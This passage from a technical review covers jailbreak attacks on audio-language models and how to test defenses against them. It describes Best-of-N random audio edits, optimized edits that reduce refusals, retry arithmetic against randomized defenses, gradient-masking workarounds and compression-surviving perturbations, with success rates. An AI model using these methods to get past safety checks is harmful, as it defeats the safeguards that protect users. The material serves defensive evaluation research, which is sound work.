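Text defenses that edit characters rely on a different kind of guarantee. SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that an adversarial suffix always fails once enough of its characters change. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that attack success declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. They replace the assumption with a measured failure rate, such as an attack working at most 5% of the time after six character changes. This is more realistic, but the rate is measured on known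 attacks that can't adapt to the defense. An audio defender could estimate how well noise disrupts known perturbations in the same way, but the result would be a forecast about similar attacks, whereas the Gaussian theorem covers every perturbation of a given size.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

Even a large certified radius wouldn't cover most of the ways to jailbreak an audio-language model:

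- **Changes of timing, speed or pitch.** These usually move the waveform much further than the certified radius, which in the 66 dB example is about 1/2,000 of the size of the speech.
- **Added speech or other audible sounds.** A second voice as loud as the first has a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 0 dB.
- **Rewording.** A story or role-play is a new recording, not a small change to the old one.
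- **Harmful requests that the model already answers under noise.** If most noisy copies get harmful answers, the theorem certifies the harmful verdict just as firmly as it would a harmless one. Seferis and colleagues couldn't certify one of their test prompts as harmless because the model mostly gave harmful answers to it.

A deployed system also never has the clean recording, only the one it receives. The certificate is still useful because distance is the same in both directions. If the system certifies its verdict on the received recording to radius $R$, every recording within that distance would get the same verdict, including the original if the attacker changed it by less than $R$. A certified harmful verdict means that no perturbation smaller than $R$ caused it, so the operator should look for the cause in the request itself or in the model's safety training.

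## Random audio changes used as an attack

The changes in speed, pitch, noise or reverberation that break an optimized perturbation can also make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. An attacker can therefore keep altering the request until the model answers one version, without using gradients.

Attackers and defenders sometimes use the same operations. Feng and colleagues attacked models with random edits that include white noise, low-pass filters, resampling, and MP3 and Opus compression. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacks text models by adding Gaussian noise to their embeddings, which Hase and colleagues do as a defense. An attacker can keep trying random draws until one succeeds, while a defender has to accept whatever a draw produces. In one small example, noise made SpeechGPT answer requests it had handled safely.

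### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) uses random changes to a request as a general attack across text, images and audio. For audio, the researchers had people read 159 harmful requests aloud. They made up to 7,200 attempts per request, each time randomly changing the recording's speed, pitch and volume and adding background sounds. A language model flagged harmful replies, and the researchers checked them by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant harmful information, even if incomplete.

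| Model | Attack success within 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 71% |
| DiVA (open, built on Llama 3 8B) | 87% |

The three commercial models date from 2024 and newer ones have long since replaced them, so these figures are not estimates for current systems. When Hughes and colleagues published the work at NeurIPS in 2025, they reported that the attack also worked on o1, an early reasoning model.

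The attack needs both varied audio and many attempts. No single edit raised the success rate much. Changing only the speed, or only the background noise, added about five percentage points at most. Repetition alone doesn't explain the results either, because over 500 attempts, the edited recordings jailbroke GPT-4o Realtime on three times as many requests as unedited recordings did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on almost five times as many.

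Success grew steadily with the number of attempts. If $S_N$ is the success rate after $N$ attempts, the researchers found that it roughly follows

$$-\ln S_N = a N^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. Every tenfold increase in attempts then shrinks $-\ln S_N$ by the same factor. With text prompts, for example, success on GPT-4o was 49% after 100 attempts, 74% after 1,000 and 89% after 10,000, and $-\ln S_N$ fell to about two fifths of its previous value each time. For audio, a curve fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 7,200 with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

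### Whether a successful recording works again

Most successful recordings work by chance and don't work reliably when sent again. Hughes and colleagues sent each of their successful recordings to Gemini 1.5 Flash another 200 times. On average, a recording got a harmful answer 15% of the time, but the median was only about 2%. The average was higher because a minority of recordings worked much more often.

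Small changes made the recordings even less reliable. The speed-changing software's output varies slightly between runs, so reapplying the same edits produced a file that sounded identical but differed slightly in more than half of its samples. This alone lowered the average from 14.6% to 9.7%. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" lowered it to 2.5%, and speeding up the request by 10% before the other edits cut it to about a tenth.

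These results could make a useless cleaning step look effective. Suppose a defender collects recordings that have each jailbroken a model once, cleans them, and finds that only 15% still work. About 15% would also have worked if resubmitted without cleaning, so the defender needs to test the untouched recordings again as a baseline. Even a real drop on old recordings is weak evidence about future attacks, because the attacker can send new versions through the cleaning step and keep whichever one works.

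Blocking known bad edits is not promising either. Hughes and colleagues applied 480 random combinations of edits to every request, and no combination worked on more than 4% of the requests. They also trained classifiers to predict from the edits and the original audio which recordings would succeed. The best classifier scored 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Cleaning could still help if it made the versions more alike. For instance, setting every recording to the same volume would undo most volume changes. Hughes and colleagues suspect that commercial systems were already doing something similar. When they removed most of the randomness from the models' replies, the audio attack lost more of its success than the text and image attacks did, perhaps because the systems filtered the incoming sound and so weakened the edits' effect. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

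### Twenty attempts against ten open models

The best recent evidence comes from the comparison that Feng and colleagues released in May 2026. They used 100 harmful requests, ten open models and at most 20 attempts per request. One version of the attack edited the signal, for example by changing its pitch or adding an echo. The other generated new speech with a different accent, emotion, age, gender, speaking rate or language. In both, the first attempt was the plain request. These are the average attack success rates, along with the share of harmless requests refused:

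| Defense | Plain harmful speech | Signal changes | Voice and language changes | Benign refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield guard | 4.4% | 18.9% | 44.1% | 30.7% |
| Defensive prompt | 0.3% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 46.1% |

The models always generated the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the increases. The signal edits left the words clear. The speech recognizer Whisper had an average word error rate of 1.9% on a sample of 160 edited recordings.

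The 45.8% reflects differences in language as well as accent and emotion. Only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English, and the rest were translations into nine other languages. Models may refuse less reliably in some of those languages, and cleaning the audio does not change the language of the request.

VoiceShield, a classifier that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model, hardly affected either attack. An attacker who can make many versions of a request can search for one that gets past both VoiceShield and the model's own refusals. The defensive prompt, a written instruction to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer harmless ones, worked far better, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

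Feng and colleagues didn't test cleaning, so their results don't show whether it would lower the 22.3% or, because it also edits the audio, raise it. An operator can find out by running all 20 attempts with and without the cleaning step and comparing the results.

### Searching for edits that preserve the meaning

Random edits waste attempts because the attacker learns nothing from the failures. *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new trial based on the results of previous ones. Its benchmark, AJailBench, starts with 1,495 text jailbreaks read aloud by synthetic voices. The optimization then searches for combinations of edits, including changes to pitch, tempo, fades and background noise, that make a model's reply less like a refusal.

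An edit that garbles the request could also prevent a refusal, so the researchers limited how strong each edit could be. They transcribed recordings edited at different strengths, scored how close each transcript was to the original text, and had people judge which ones still meant the same thing. The limits on tempo were fairly narrow because the meaning quickly degraded below 0.6 or above 1.2 times normal speed. The researchers also checked by hand that people could understand all the edited recordings.

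The next table compares the original recordings with the optimized ones. Another language model rated relevance from 1 to 5 and judged whether each reply violated a usage policy.

| Model | No refusal phrase | Policy violation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 35.6% → 43.3% | 57.7% → 47.1% | 1.8 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% → 52.6% | 66.4% → 53.7% | 3.1 → 2.7 |
| DiVA | 58.0% → 67.4% | 58.0% → 50.3% | 2.7 → 2.6 |
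| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% → 73.7% | 77.3% → 75.3% | 3.3 → 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% → 31.4% | 35.0% → 24.9% | 2.8 → 2.6 |

The first column only counts replies that contain no phrase such as "Sorry, I can't". Song and colleagues report it as attack success, and they conclude in their abstract in the ACL conference proceedings (July 2026) that small edits can significantly reduce safety. All five models refused less often, but they also committed fewer policy violations. Their replies also became less relevant, so some of the extra "successes" are probably confused answers.

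The fall in violations is also uncertain, because the "before" and "after" figures may cover different sets of recordings. The violation rates for the original recordings are identical to those for the full benchmark, while the other measures differ from their full-benchmark values. A separate harmfulness score rose for four of the five models, mostly by very little. The search clearly made refusals less common, but the evidence that it produced more harmful answers is weak.

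### How retries wear down a randomized defense

A randomized defense gives the attacker another source of luck, because the same file can fail once and succeed the next time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If the defense fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ attempts is

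$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If a defense fails only 2% of the time, the chance that it holds for 100 attempts is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. The attacker therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and that chance passes one half at the 35th attempt.

Measured success usually grows more slowly than this, because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. If request $i$ has its own failure probability $p_i$, the success rate over $R$ requests is

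$$S_N = 1 - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}(1-p_i)^N.$$

The attacker succeeds on the easy requests in the first few attempts and is left with the hard ones. The table compares three defenses that all fail on 2% of single attempts. In the mixed case, an attempt has a 15% chance of succeeding for a tenth of the requests, 1% for four tenths, and 0.2% for the other half.

| Attempts | Every request at 2% | Mixed requests | One request in 50 always succeeds, the rest never |
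|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 44% | 2% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 93% | 2% |

A defender therefore can't predict from a single-attempt failure rate how the system will hold up under retries. If every request had a 7.1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 77% of the time. In the results from Feng and colleagues, the actual figure with signal changes was 22.3%.

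The number of attempts a jailbreak takes seems to depend partly on the request. With text prompts, Hughes and colleagues found that requests that took the most attempts on one model also tended to take the most on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

Biroli argues that this variation also makes the power law only approximate. His model gives each request its own typical difficulty and each altered version a random extra obstacle. Under these assumptions, the exponent changes slowly as attempts accumulate. After fitting the model's five parameters to at most 100 variations per prompt, Biroli could predict results for up to 10,000. The tests used text models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether the same curve fits audio.

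To measure resistance to retries, a defender has to run many attempts on each request and record the results for each request separately. If the defense withstands all 100 attempts on a request, its failure rate could still be as high as 3% per attempt (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding within 100 further attempts.

### Voting, fixed randomness and retry limits

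Majority voting makes each attempt less likely to succeed. If each noisy copy has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, an attempt against a three-copy vote has about a 0.12% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds falls from 87% to 11%. With 11 copies, that chance is negligible. But if the attacker finds a version of the audio whose noisy copies produce harmful answers 20% of the time, it has a 1.2% chance of beating an 11-copy vote, and submitting it 100 times gives a 69% chance of at least one success.

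The replay results suggest that a vote would stop many Best-of-N successes but not all. Half of the successful recordings worked about 2% of the time or less. Since the average was 15%, the other half must have worked at least 28% of the time on average, and some may have exceeded 50%, the point beyond which voting helps the attacker. An attacker facing a vote would have to search for those more reliable recordings, which should take many more attempts, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

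Fixing the randomness removes the benefit of resubmitting an identical file. Lucas and colleagues did this for image classifiers by resetting the random seed before every prediction. Over repeated attempts, the fixed version's accuracy did not change, while ordinary randomized smoothing became less accurate, even when it took a vote across 100 copies.

The researchers also measured how much robustness against a white-box attacker is lost by fixing the randomness. With five or more copies, fixed and random smoothing were about equally robust. A diffusion-based purifier was 88% accurate under attack with fresh noise and 67% accurate with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns matched fresh noise. A small set of patterns may therefore be enough, and it gives an attacker only a few different outcomes for each file.

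An attacker can optimize around noise patterns that everyone shares, so a defender could generate the noise from a secret key and the file's contents. Identical files would then always get identical noise. However, changing a single audio sample would produce new noise, and Best-of-N attackers already change the whole recording on each attempt. The defender could instead base the noise on the transcript, which most edits barely change, but the edited recordings would still differ.

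An attacker can also exploit the model's own randomness if it samples its replies. In Biroli's model, asking for several replies to one version of a hard request helps the attacker nearly as much as making the same number of new versions. Always choosing the most likely token removes that option, but random edits still tripled the attack success rate on the open models Feng and colleagues tested, which already chose tokens this way.

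Limiting retries works regardless of where the randomness comes from. In the mixed example above, stopping the attacker after 10 attempts instead of 100 lowers success from 44% to 13%. The limit needs to be low, since the results on open models took only 20 attempts. Hughes and colleagues also combined random edits with a spoken introduction optimized to weaken refusals. With the introduction, 31 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 24 on Gemini 1.5 Flash matched the success of 6,000 attempts without it.

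To enforce a limit on repeated attempts, an operator must recognize the same request in different recordings. Comparing transcripts should catch most edits to the audio signal, but catching translated requests requires comparing their meaning. People also repeat harmless questions when a voice assistant mishears them, so it makes sense to count only requests that the model has refused. Attackers can spread their attempts over several accounts, so the limit is only as effective as the operator's control over who can open an account.

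## Testing a defense against an attacker who knows it is there

Best-of-N attackers get past a defense by trying repeatedly, without learning how it works. An attacker who knows how the defense works can design audio to get past it. Most of the encouraging results for input cleaning come from tests without such an attacker. In these tests, researchers made perturbations for an undefended model, switched the defense on and counted how many still worked.

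### Why fixed attacks overstate a defense

A test of this kind mainly measures how fragile the old perturbations are. Let $S$ be the chance of a harmful answer, $D$ the defense, and $\delta_0$ the perturbation that the attacker found without it. A fixed attack measures the left side of

$$S\big(D(x+\delta_0)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} S\big(D(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a size limit that $\delta_0$ also meets. The defender needs to know the right side. An adaptive attack searches for it but may not find the best perturbation, so even an adaptive test can make a defense look stronger than it is.

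In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses for text models. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers checked the successes by hand because an attack can also exploit an automatic judge's mistakes.

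None of the twelve defenses cleans audio, but one, MELON, resembles the WaveGuard detector. MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with an unrelated one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. An automated search given no information about this check still got past it 76% of the time, and the success rate rose to 95% when the search was given full details of the check.

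Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. An audio defense needs human testers too, since people can change their wording and their voice in ways an automated search wouldn't cover.

An adaptive test can still be weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, so the researchers concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

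Some researchers also use the word "adaptive" loosely. *SARSteer*, which defends audio-language models by steering them toward refusal, reports "adaptive" attacks on Kimi-Audio. These were two existing text attacks read aloud by a speech synthesizer, with 50 samples each. The defense cut their success rates from 58% to 10% and from 14% to 6%. These results are useful, but they belong with the fixed tests because neither attack was designed around the defense.

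### Gradient masking

Attackers who optimize a perturbation need a gradient to follow. A defense causes gradient masking if it has no useful gradient. Perturbations that defeat the defense may still exist, but the usual search doesn't find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three causes, and all of them occur in audio cleaning:

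- **Steps without a usable derivative.** Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so a small change to a sample usually has no effect on the rounded value, and the gradient is zero. Quantization and codecs both round.
- **Randomness.** If the defender adds noise, a gradient computed with one draw of the noise partly reflects that draw and may point in the wrong direction for the next one.
- **Long chains of computation.** A diffusion purifier runs its network several times in a row. A gradient passed back through all the runs can shrink to almost nothing or become uselessly large.

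Attackers get around a step without a derivative by treating it as if it changed nothing, but only when computing the gradient. Let $g$ be the cleaning step and $f$ the attacker's objective on the model. If $g$ returns something close to its input, then at a recording $\hat x$,

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

Each step of the optimization is slightly wrong, but the errors matter less over many steps. If $g$ changes the recording a lot, the attacker can instead use a smooth approximation of $g$ when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation.

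The main danger for an evaluator is using an attack that approximates the defense poorly, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. A vocoder returns a waveform that sounds like the original but can differ greatly in its individual samples, so the vocoder defense tested by Joshi and colleagues could look nearly perfect until the attacker used its exact gradient.

### Expectation over transformation

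Against a random defense, the attacker can optimize the average result over all the random choices that the defense might make. Let $t$ be one random transformation, such as adding one draw of noise, and $T$ the distribution it comes from. If $c$ measures how strongly the model leans toward complying, the attacker looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\,c\big(t(x+\delta)\big)\big].$$

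Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the attacker estimates its gradient from $k$ random draws:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[c\big(t(x+\delta)\big)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\delta\, c\big(t_i(x+\delta)\big).$$

Averaging the gradient over $k$ random draws gives a Monte Carlo estimate. The part of the gradient that all draws share stays the same, while the part that varies between draws shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 100 draws, the varying part is a tenth as large as with one.

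The attacker only needs to know what kind of noise the defender adds, so drawing fresh noise for every request doesn't stop this method. The attacker does all the extra computation offline, so the operator sees no unusual traffic.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses for image classifiers that one leading conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack for three of the defenses that resemble audio cleaning, though the audio equivalents are only rough.

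| Image defense | Closest audio equivalent | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, reduced color depth and three other transformations | Codecs and quantization | over 60% for the best | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random time shifts | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which regenerates the image | Diffusion purification | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing defense had considered an attack averaged over many random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. The attack that succeeded averaged over a sample of those choices. It worked even when Athalye and colleagues counted an image as a success only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

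A few defenses withstand these methods. Adversarial training, one of the two that didn't rely on masked gradients, kept the 47% accuracy its designers had reported. In audio, AudioPure held up fairly well in a test with both exact gradients and averaging, but only against quiet perturbations.

### Noise against an informed attacker

The main evidence for added noise on an audio-language model is one small experiment by Peri and colleagues. They attacked the S-FlanT5 model that had speech-recognition training, first without a defense and then with noise at 24 dB that the attacker could prepare for. The middle row comes from their earlier test with fixed perturbations.

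| Defense and attacker | Attack success | Average signal-to-perturbation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90.9% | 60 dB |
| Noise, attacker unaware | 2.5% | 60 dB |
| Noise, attacker aware | 68.2% | 10 dB |

One reading is that the attacker broke the defense. Knowing about the noise raised the attacker's success rate from 2.5% to 68.2%, about three quarters of the rate without any defense. When users jailbreak their own sessions, the defense only lowers their success rate from 91% to 68%.

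Peri and colleagues prefer the other reading, that the noise forced the attacker to be much louder. The 50 dB difference is about 316 times the amplitude. At 10 dB, anyone in the room would hear the perturbation, so the defense does offer protection if the attacker has to go unnoticed.

Each reading is correct for the attacker it describes. An operator can't easily use the second to protect against the first kind of attacker by rejecting noisy recordings, because a question asked on a busy street can be just as noisy.

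Neither number is very precise. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, because the researchers stopped each attack after 100 steps. About 60% of the attacks on the defended model had succeeded after 50 steps, and the rate rose slowly after that. The researchers say a larger budget could produce more jailbreaks. They also don't describe averaging the gradient over several draws of noise.

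Luck may have pushed the rate up, however. The attack stopped at the first reply that the judge labeled unsafe and relevant, so if the system drew new noise at every step, each step was also another chance to get lucky. Some of the successful recordings might fail with different noise, and some of the labels might be wrong. Checking this would require replaying those recordings with fresh noise and running a control in which random noise at 10 dB gets the same 100 tries.

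10 dB is also not the quietest perturbation that would work. Peri and colleagues let the informed attacker make larger changes at each step, which they found necessary for success, and ended the attack at the first jailbreak without trying to make the perturbation quieter. A more careful attacker might succeed with a much quieter one. In the worked example for speech, the smoothing theorem covered only attacks quieter than about 66 dB, so nobody knows where between 66 and 10 dB the defense starts to fail.

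### Smoothing against an informed attacker

Olivier and Raj tested smoothing more thoroughly in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. Their attacker targeted a speech recognizer, averaging gradients over draws of the smoothing noise and approximating the gradient of the speech-enhancement step. In the hardest test for the defender, the attacker could make the perturbation as loud as necessary to get the recognizer to output a chosen sentence.

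Every defense failed that test in the sense that the attacker got almost exactly the sentence they wanted. With smoothing, the final transcripts differed from it by only 4% to 8% of the words. What changed was how loud the attacker had to be:

| Defense | Word error rate on ordinary speech | Signal-to-perturbation ratio needed | Attack amplitude compared with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB | 1 |
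| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB | 3.5 times |
| Noise, recognizer trained on noise | 9% | 14 dB | 4.5 times |
| Noise, then speech enhancement | 20% | 10 dB | 7 times |
| Louder noise, recognizer trained on noise | 14% | 8 dB | 9 times |
| Louder noise, then speech enhancement | 36% | 5 dB | 13 times |

MP3 compression did nearly as well as the milder form of smoothing with a retrained recognizer, and it needs neither retraining nor 16 runs of the model. Adding speech enhancement or louder noise makes smoothing clearly better than MP3, but either one causes more errors on ordinary speech. With both, the recognizer gets more than a third of ordinary words wrong.

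The defense forced the attacker in this test to make the perturbation at most 22 dB louder, compared with 50 dB in SpeechGuard. But this recognizer was harder to attack from the start. Even without a defense, controlling the whole transcript took a perturbation loud enough to lower the signal-to-noise ratio to 27 dB. The final ratios are similar, between 5 and 14 dB for smoothing and 10 dB for SpeechGuard. In both cases the attacker succeeded by making the perturbation about as loud as the defender's noise or louder.

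Olivier and Raj also measured how much the averaging contributed, using an attack that only tries to cause transcription errors. Averaging raised the word error rate from 29% to 34% at 35 dB and from 66% to 70% at 20 dB. The gap is uncertain, because the paper gives two different noise levels for this comparison, and its main results list 77% instead of 70% for the louder of them.

One possible reason for such a small gap, despite the results on images, is that an attack with many steps meets new noise at each step, so it partly averages over the noise even if each gradient uses a single draw. If so, the lack of explicit averaging in the SpeechGuard test may not have mattered much. An attack with a vaguer goal, such as causing any error, may also need a less accurate gradient than one that aims for a chosen reply.

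*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison of audio transformations. It tested 22 of them on speaker recognition, including added noise, waveform smoothing, filters and seven kinds of codec compression. Most became ineffective once the attacker adapted, but most of the random ones still resisted an adaptive attacker who could only submit recordings and read the results. This fits the idea that randomness mainly makes the gradient harder to estimate.

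Some codecs also resisted attackers who had full access and approximated the gradient. Their resistance could mean that they remove perturbations, or only that the approximation was poor, as it was in the later study of neural codecs by Prescott and colleagues. The ranking of codecs depended on the attacker. MP3 and AAC with a variable bit rate were harder to defeat than the constant-bit-rate versions when the attacker had no gradients, but easier when the attacker had them.

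### An attack built to survive compression

Until 2026, compression looked like one of the better defenses for audio-language models. Sadasivan and colleagues had found that EnCodec stopped their noise clip almost every time. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, from May 2026, tested conventional codecs against an attacker who prepares for compression.

The researchers compared two attacks on Qwen2-Audio. One placed its perturbation in a neural codec's internal representation, and the other changed the waveform directly. The researchers prepared both attacks for Opus compression in the same way and made them equally loud. The attacker started with 50 recordings of ordinary banking questions and wanted the model to output a chosen sentence, such as one approving a transfer. An attack counted as a success only if the reply contained that exact sentence. The table gives success rates for bit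 rates from 64 to 192 kilobits per second.

| Codec | Perturbation in the codec's representation | Perturbation in the waveform |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 80–88% | 22–26% |
| MP3 | 74–90% | 22–24% |
| AAC | 2% | 0% |

The waveform attack used both standard methods, approximating gradients and averaging over random compression settings. A defender who ran only that attack could truthfully have reported an adaptive test in which the attacker failed three times out of four. The other attack succeeded because it searched for perturbations in a better place, which supports Tramèr and colleagues' view that evaluators have to think about each defense separately.

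The researchers attribute the whole gap to where the perturbation lies in the frequency spectrum. The attack in the codec's representation put 88% of its energy below 4 kHz, which codecs preserve best, compared with 70% for the waveform attack. But the waveform attack did no better at 192 kilobits per second than at 64, even though Opus loses very little speech at 192, so the attack may have been weak even before compression.

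The concentration at low frequencies makes combining methods less promising for defenders. Resampling to 8 kHz and back removes only frequencies above 4 kHz, so it would leave most of this perturbation in place. Compression at very low bit rates worked better. Opus at 16 kilobits per second reduced the attack's success rate on Qwen2-Audio to 10%, and MP3 at 24 kilobits per second or below reduced it to zero. On a second model, Qwen2.5-Omni, the attack still succeeded 36% of the time at the same Opus setting.

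AAC looks like the exception, but the attacker had prepared for Opus and not for AAC. The attacker hadn't prepared for MP3 either, and MP3 didn't help. On the banking recordings, AAC kept the attack's success rate at 2% or less for Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, but the attack still succeeded 54% to 66% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni. When the attacker hid the perturbation in music instead of speech, a substantial share of the attacks survived AAC on all three models. An operator could easily add AAC as an obstacle, but nobody has shown that it would stop an attacker who prepared for it.

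Several limits keep these results from applying directly to jailbreaks:

- The attacker had full access to the model's gradients. A perturbation made for one of the three models didn't work on the other two, so the attack doesn't yet threaten a model whose weights are secret.
- The researchers tested command injection, not refusal. Forcing an exact sentence requires more control over the output than getting some harmful answer does. On the other hand, safety training rarely covers sentences like these, and in AudioJailbreak a fixed phrase was easier to force than a detailed harmful answer.
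- The perturbation was loud, at about 5.8 dB or half the amplitude of the speech. The words remained intelligible, but the results don't show that quiet attacks survive compression.
- The codecs used as defenses were all conventional. EnCodec itself might preserve a perturbation made in its own representation, but the study didn't try it as a defense.

### A checklist for a fair evaluation

Athalye and colleagues ask designers to make specific claims that others can test. The designer of an audio defense might claim that an attacker who has full knowledge of the noise, but is limited to perturbations at least 30 dB below the speech, succeeds on at most 10% of requests with ten tries at each. To support such a claim, an evaluator should settle the following points.

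1. Decide what the attacker knows. The attacker should have the complete defense, including the type and level of its noise, but not the particular draws. Design the attack only after the defense is final, and repeat the test if anything changes. If the model's weights are secret, test transferred perturbations and attacks that only submit recordings as well. Run an unaware attacker too, as a comparison.

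2. Set the budget by the attacker's real limits. Offline computation is cheap, so continue the optimization until success stops rising, and publish the curve. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defense isn't more robust because breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one, and Nasr and colleagues say the same about a day on a cluster of processors. Attempts on the live system are different. There a limit makes sense if the operator actually enforces it.

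3. Report success at several levels of loudness, including no limit at all. A single average, such as 10 dB, doesn't show how success would change if the attacker had to be quieter. Use the same attack with and without the defense, let it search for the quietest perturbation that works, and say whether the attacker is the user or someone who has to avoid notice.

4. Repeat every attack and choose the right count. In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen and colleagues played perturbations made on Qwen-Audio to Mini-Omni. These succeeded in 17.3% of single trials, but 57.5% of them worked at least once in ten. The higher figure matters for users who can try again, and the lower one for an attacker with a single chance. Use fresh noise in every trial, and don't count the trial in which the attack first succeeded.

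5. Let the attacker pick the best attack for each request, instead of averaging over attacks. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the VoiceShield guard lowered the average success rate over all attacks from 24.5% to 16.5%, which looks like a useful improvement. But an attacker who simply chose changes of voice and language would still have succeeded on 44.1% of requests.

6. Look for signs of masked gradients before believing a low success rate. Athalye and colleagues list five, which translate to audio as follows:
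   - An attack with one large step does better than one with many small steps.
   - An attacker without gradients, or with perturbations from another model, does better than one with full access.
   - Random noise of the same loudness finds jailbreaks that the optimized attack misses.
   - Letting the attacker be louder doesn't raise the success rate.
   - With no limit on loudness, the attack still doesn't always succeed.

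The last sign is harder to interpret for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker who can change an image without limit can turn it into a picture of something else, so any classifier should fail. A jailbreak also requires the model to give a harmful and relevant answer, and some models may never do that for certain requests, whatever the audio. The attack on SpeechGuard's noise defense had no loudness limit and had a success rate of 68.2%, compared with 90.9% for the attack on the undefended model. The same model gave harmful answers more often without the noise, so at least part of the difference may come from an attack that stopped too early or followed a poor gradient.

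## Measuring what the defense costs ordinary users

Few recordings contain an attack, but a cleaning step alters all of them, so its side effects can affect every user. Researchers have studied these effects far less than attack success.

### Comparing answers with and without the defense

An evaluator can send the same harmless requests with the defense on and off, then compare the share of helpful answers, the word error rate, the share of refusals and the delay before the reply starts. All four measures are necessary because, for example, the refusal rate and the delay don't show whether the model answered the wrong question. The evaluator should count refusals separately because quieter noise may not prevent them. The test should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because noise can probably cause refusals most easily on these.

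The evaluator should also run the undefended system twice, to see how many answers change by chance.

Scores that predict how good the cleaned audio will sound to people are a poor substitute for this test. In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, Okocha and Grant (2026) passed recordings of conversations through seven neural codecs at various settings. One setting of a codec called WavTokenizer ranked first on a common predicted-quality score but 28th on word error rate, at 68%.

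### How much noise lowers helpfulness

Peri and colleagues tested their models on 100 harmless requests, including math, coding and rewriting tasks, read aloud by a speech synthesizer. They used Claude 2.1 to judge whether each answer was helpful.

| Model | No noise | Noise at 60 dB | Noise at 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5, with speech-recognition training | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| S-Mistral | 79% | 70% | 71% |
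| S-Mistral-FT | 81% | 73% | 69% |

The researchers conclude that noise protects the models with "minimal impact" on their usefulness. In an appendix, they put the loss at no more than 15% for the stronger models. That percentage is relative to the helpful answers a model gave without the defense. S-Mistral-FT lost 12 of 81, about one in seven, which most operators would not call minimal. S-FlanT5 lost 12 of 42, or 29%.

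The size of the loss is uncertain with only 100 questions. If the two S-Mistral-FT runs had used different questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point drop would be roughly 0 to 24 points. They used the same questions, which should narrow the interval, but the published totals don't show how many answers got better and how many got worse, which is needed to calculate it. The direction is clearer, because all three models did worse at both noise levels.

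Surprisingly, noise as faint as 60 dB lowered scores by 7 to 9 points. The models had learned question answering from synthetic speech, and the test used the same synthesizer. Synthetic speech can be almost perfectly silent between words, and even faint noise removes that silence. Real microphones usually add more noise than this, so 60 dB noise may lower scores less for real users. Peri and colleagues didn't test that, but they suggest training on noisy recordings to reduce the loss.

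The researchers also didn't measure helpfulness at 48 dB, which gave most of the protection, or at 24 dB, the level they used against an informed attacker. They didn't count wrongful refusals separately either, although they noticed that S-Mistral-FT was sometimes too cautious with harmless questions.

### Word errors

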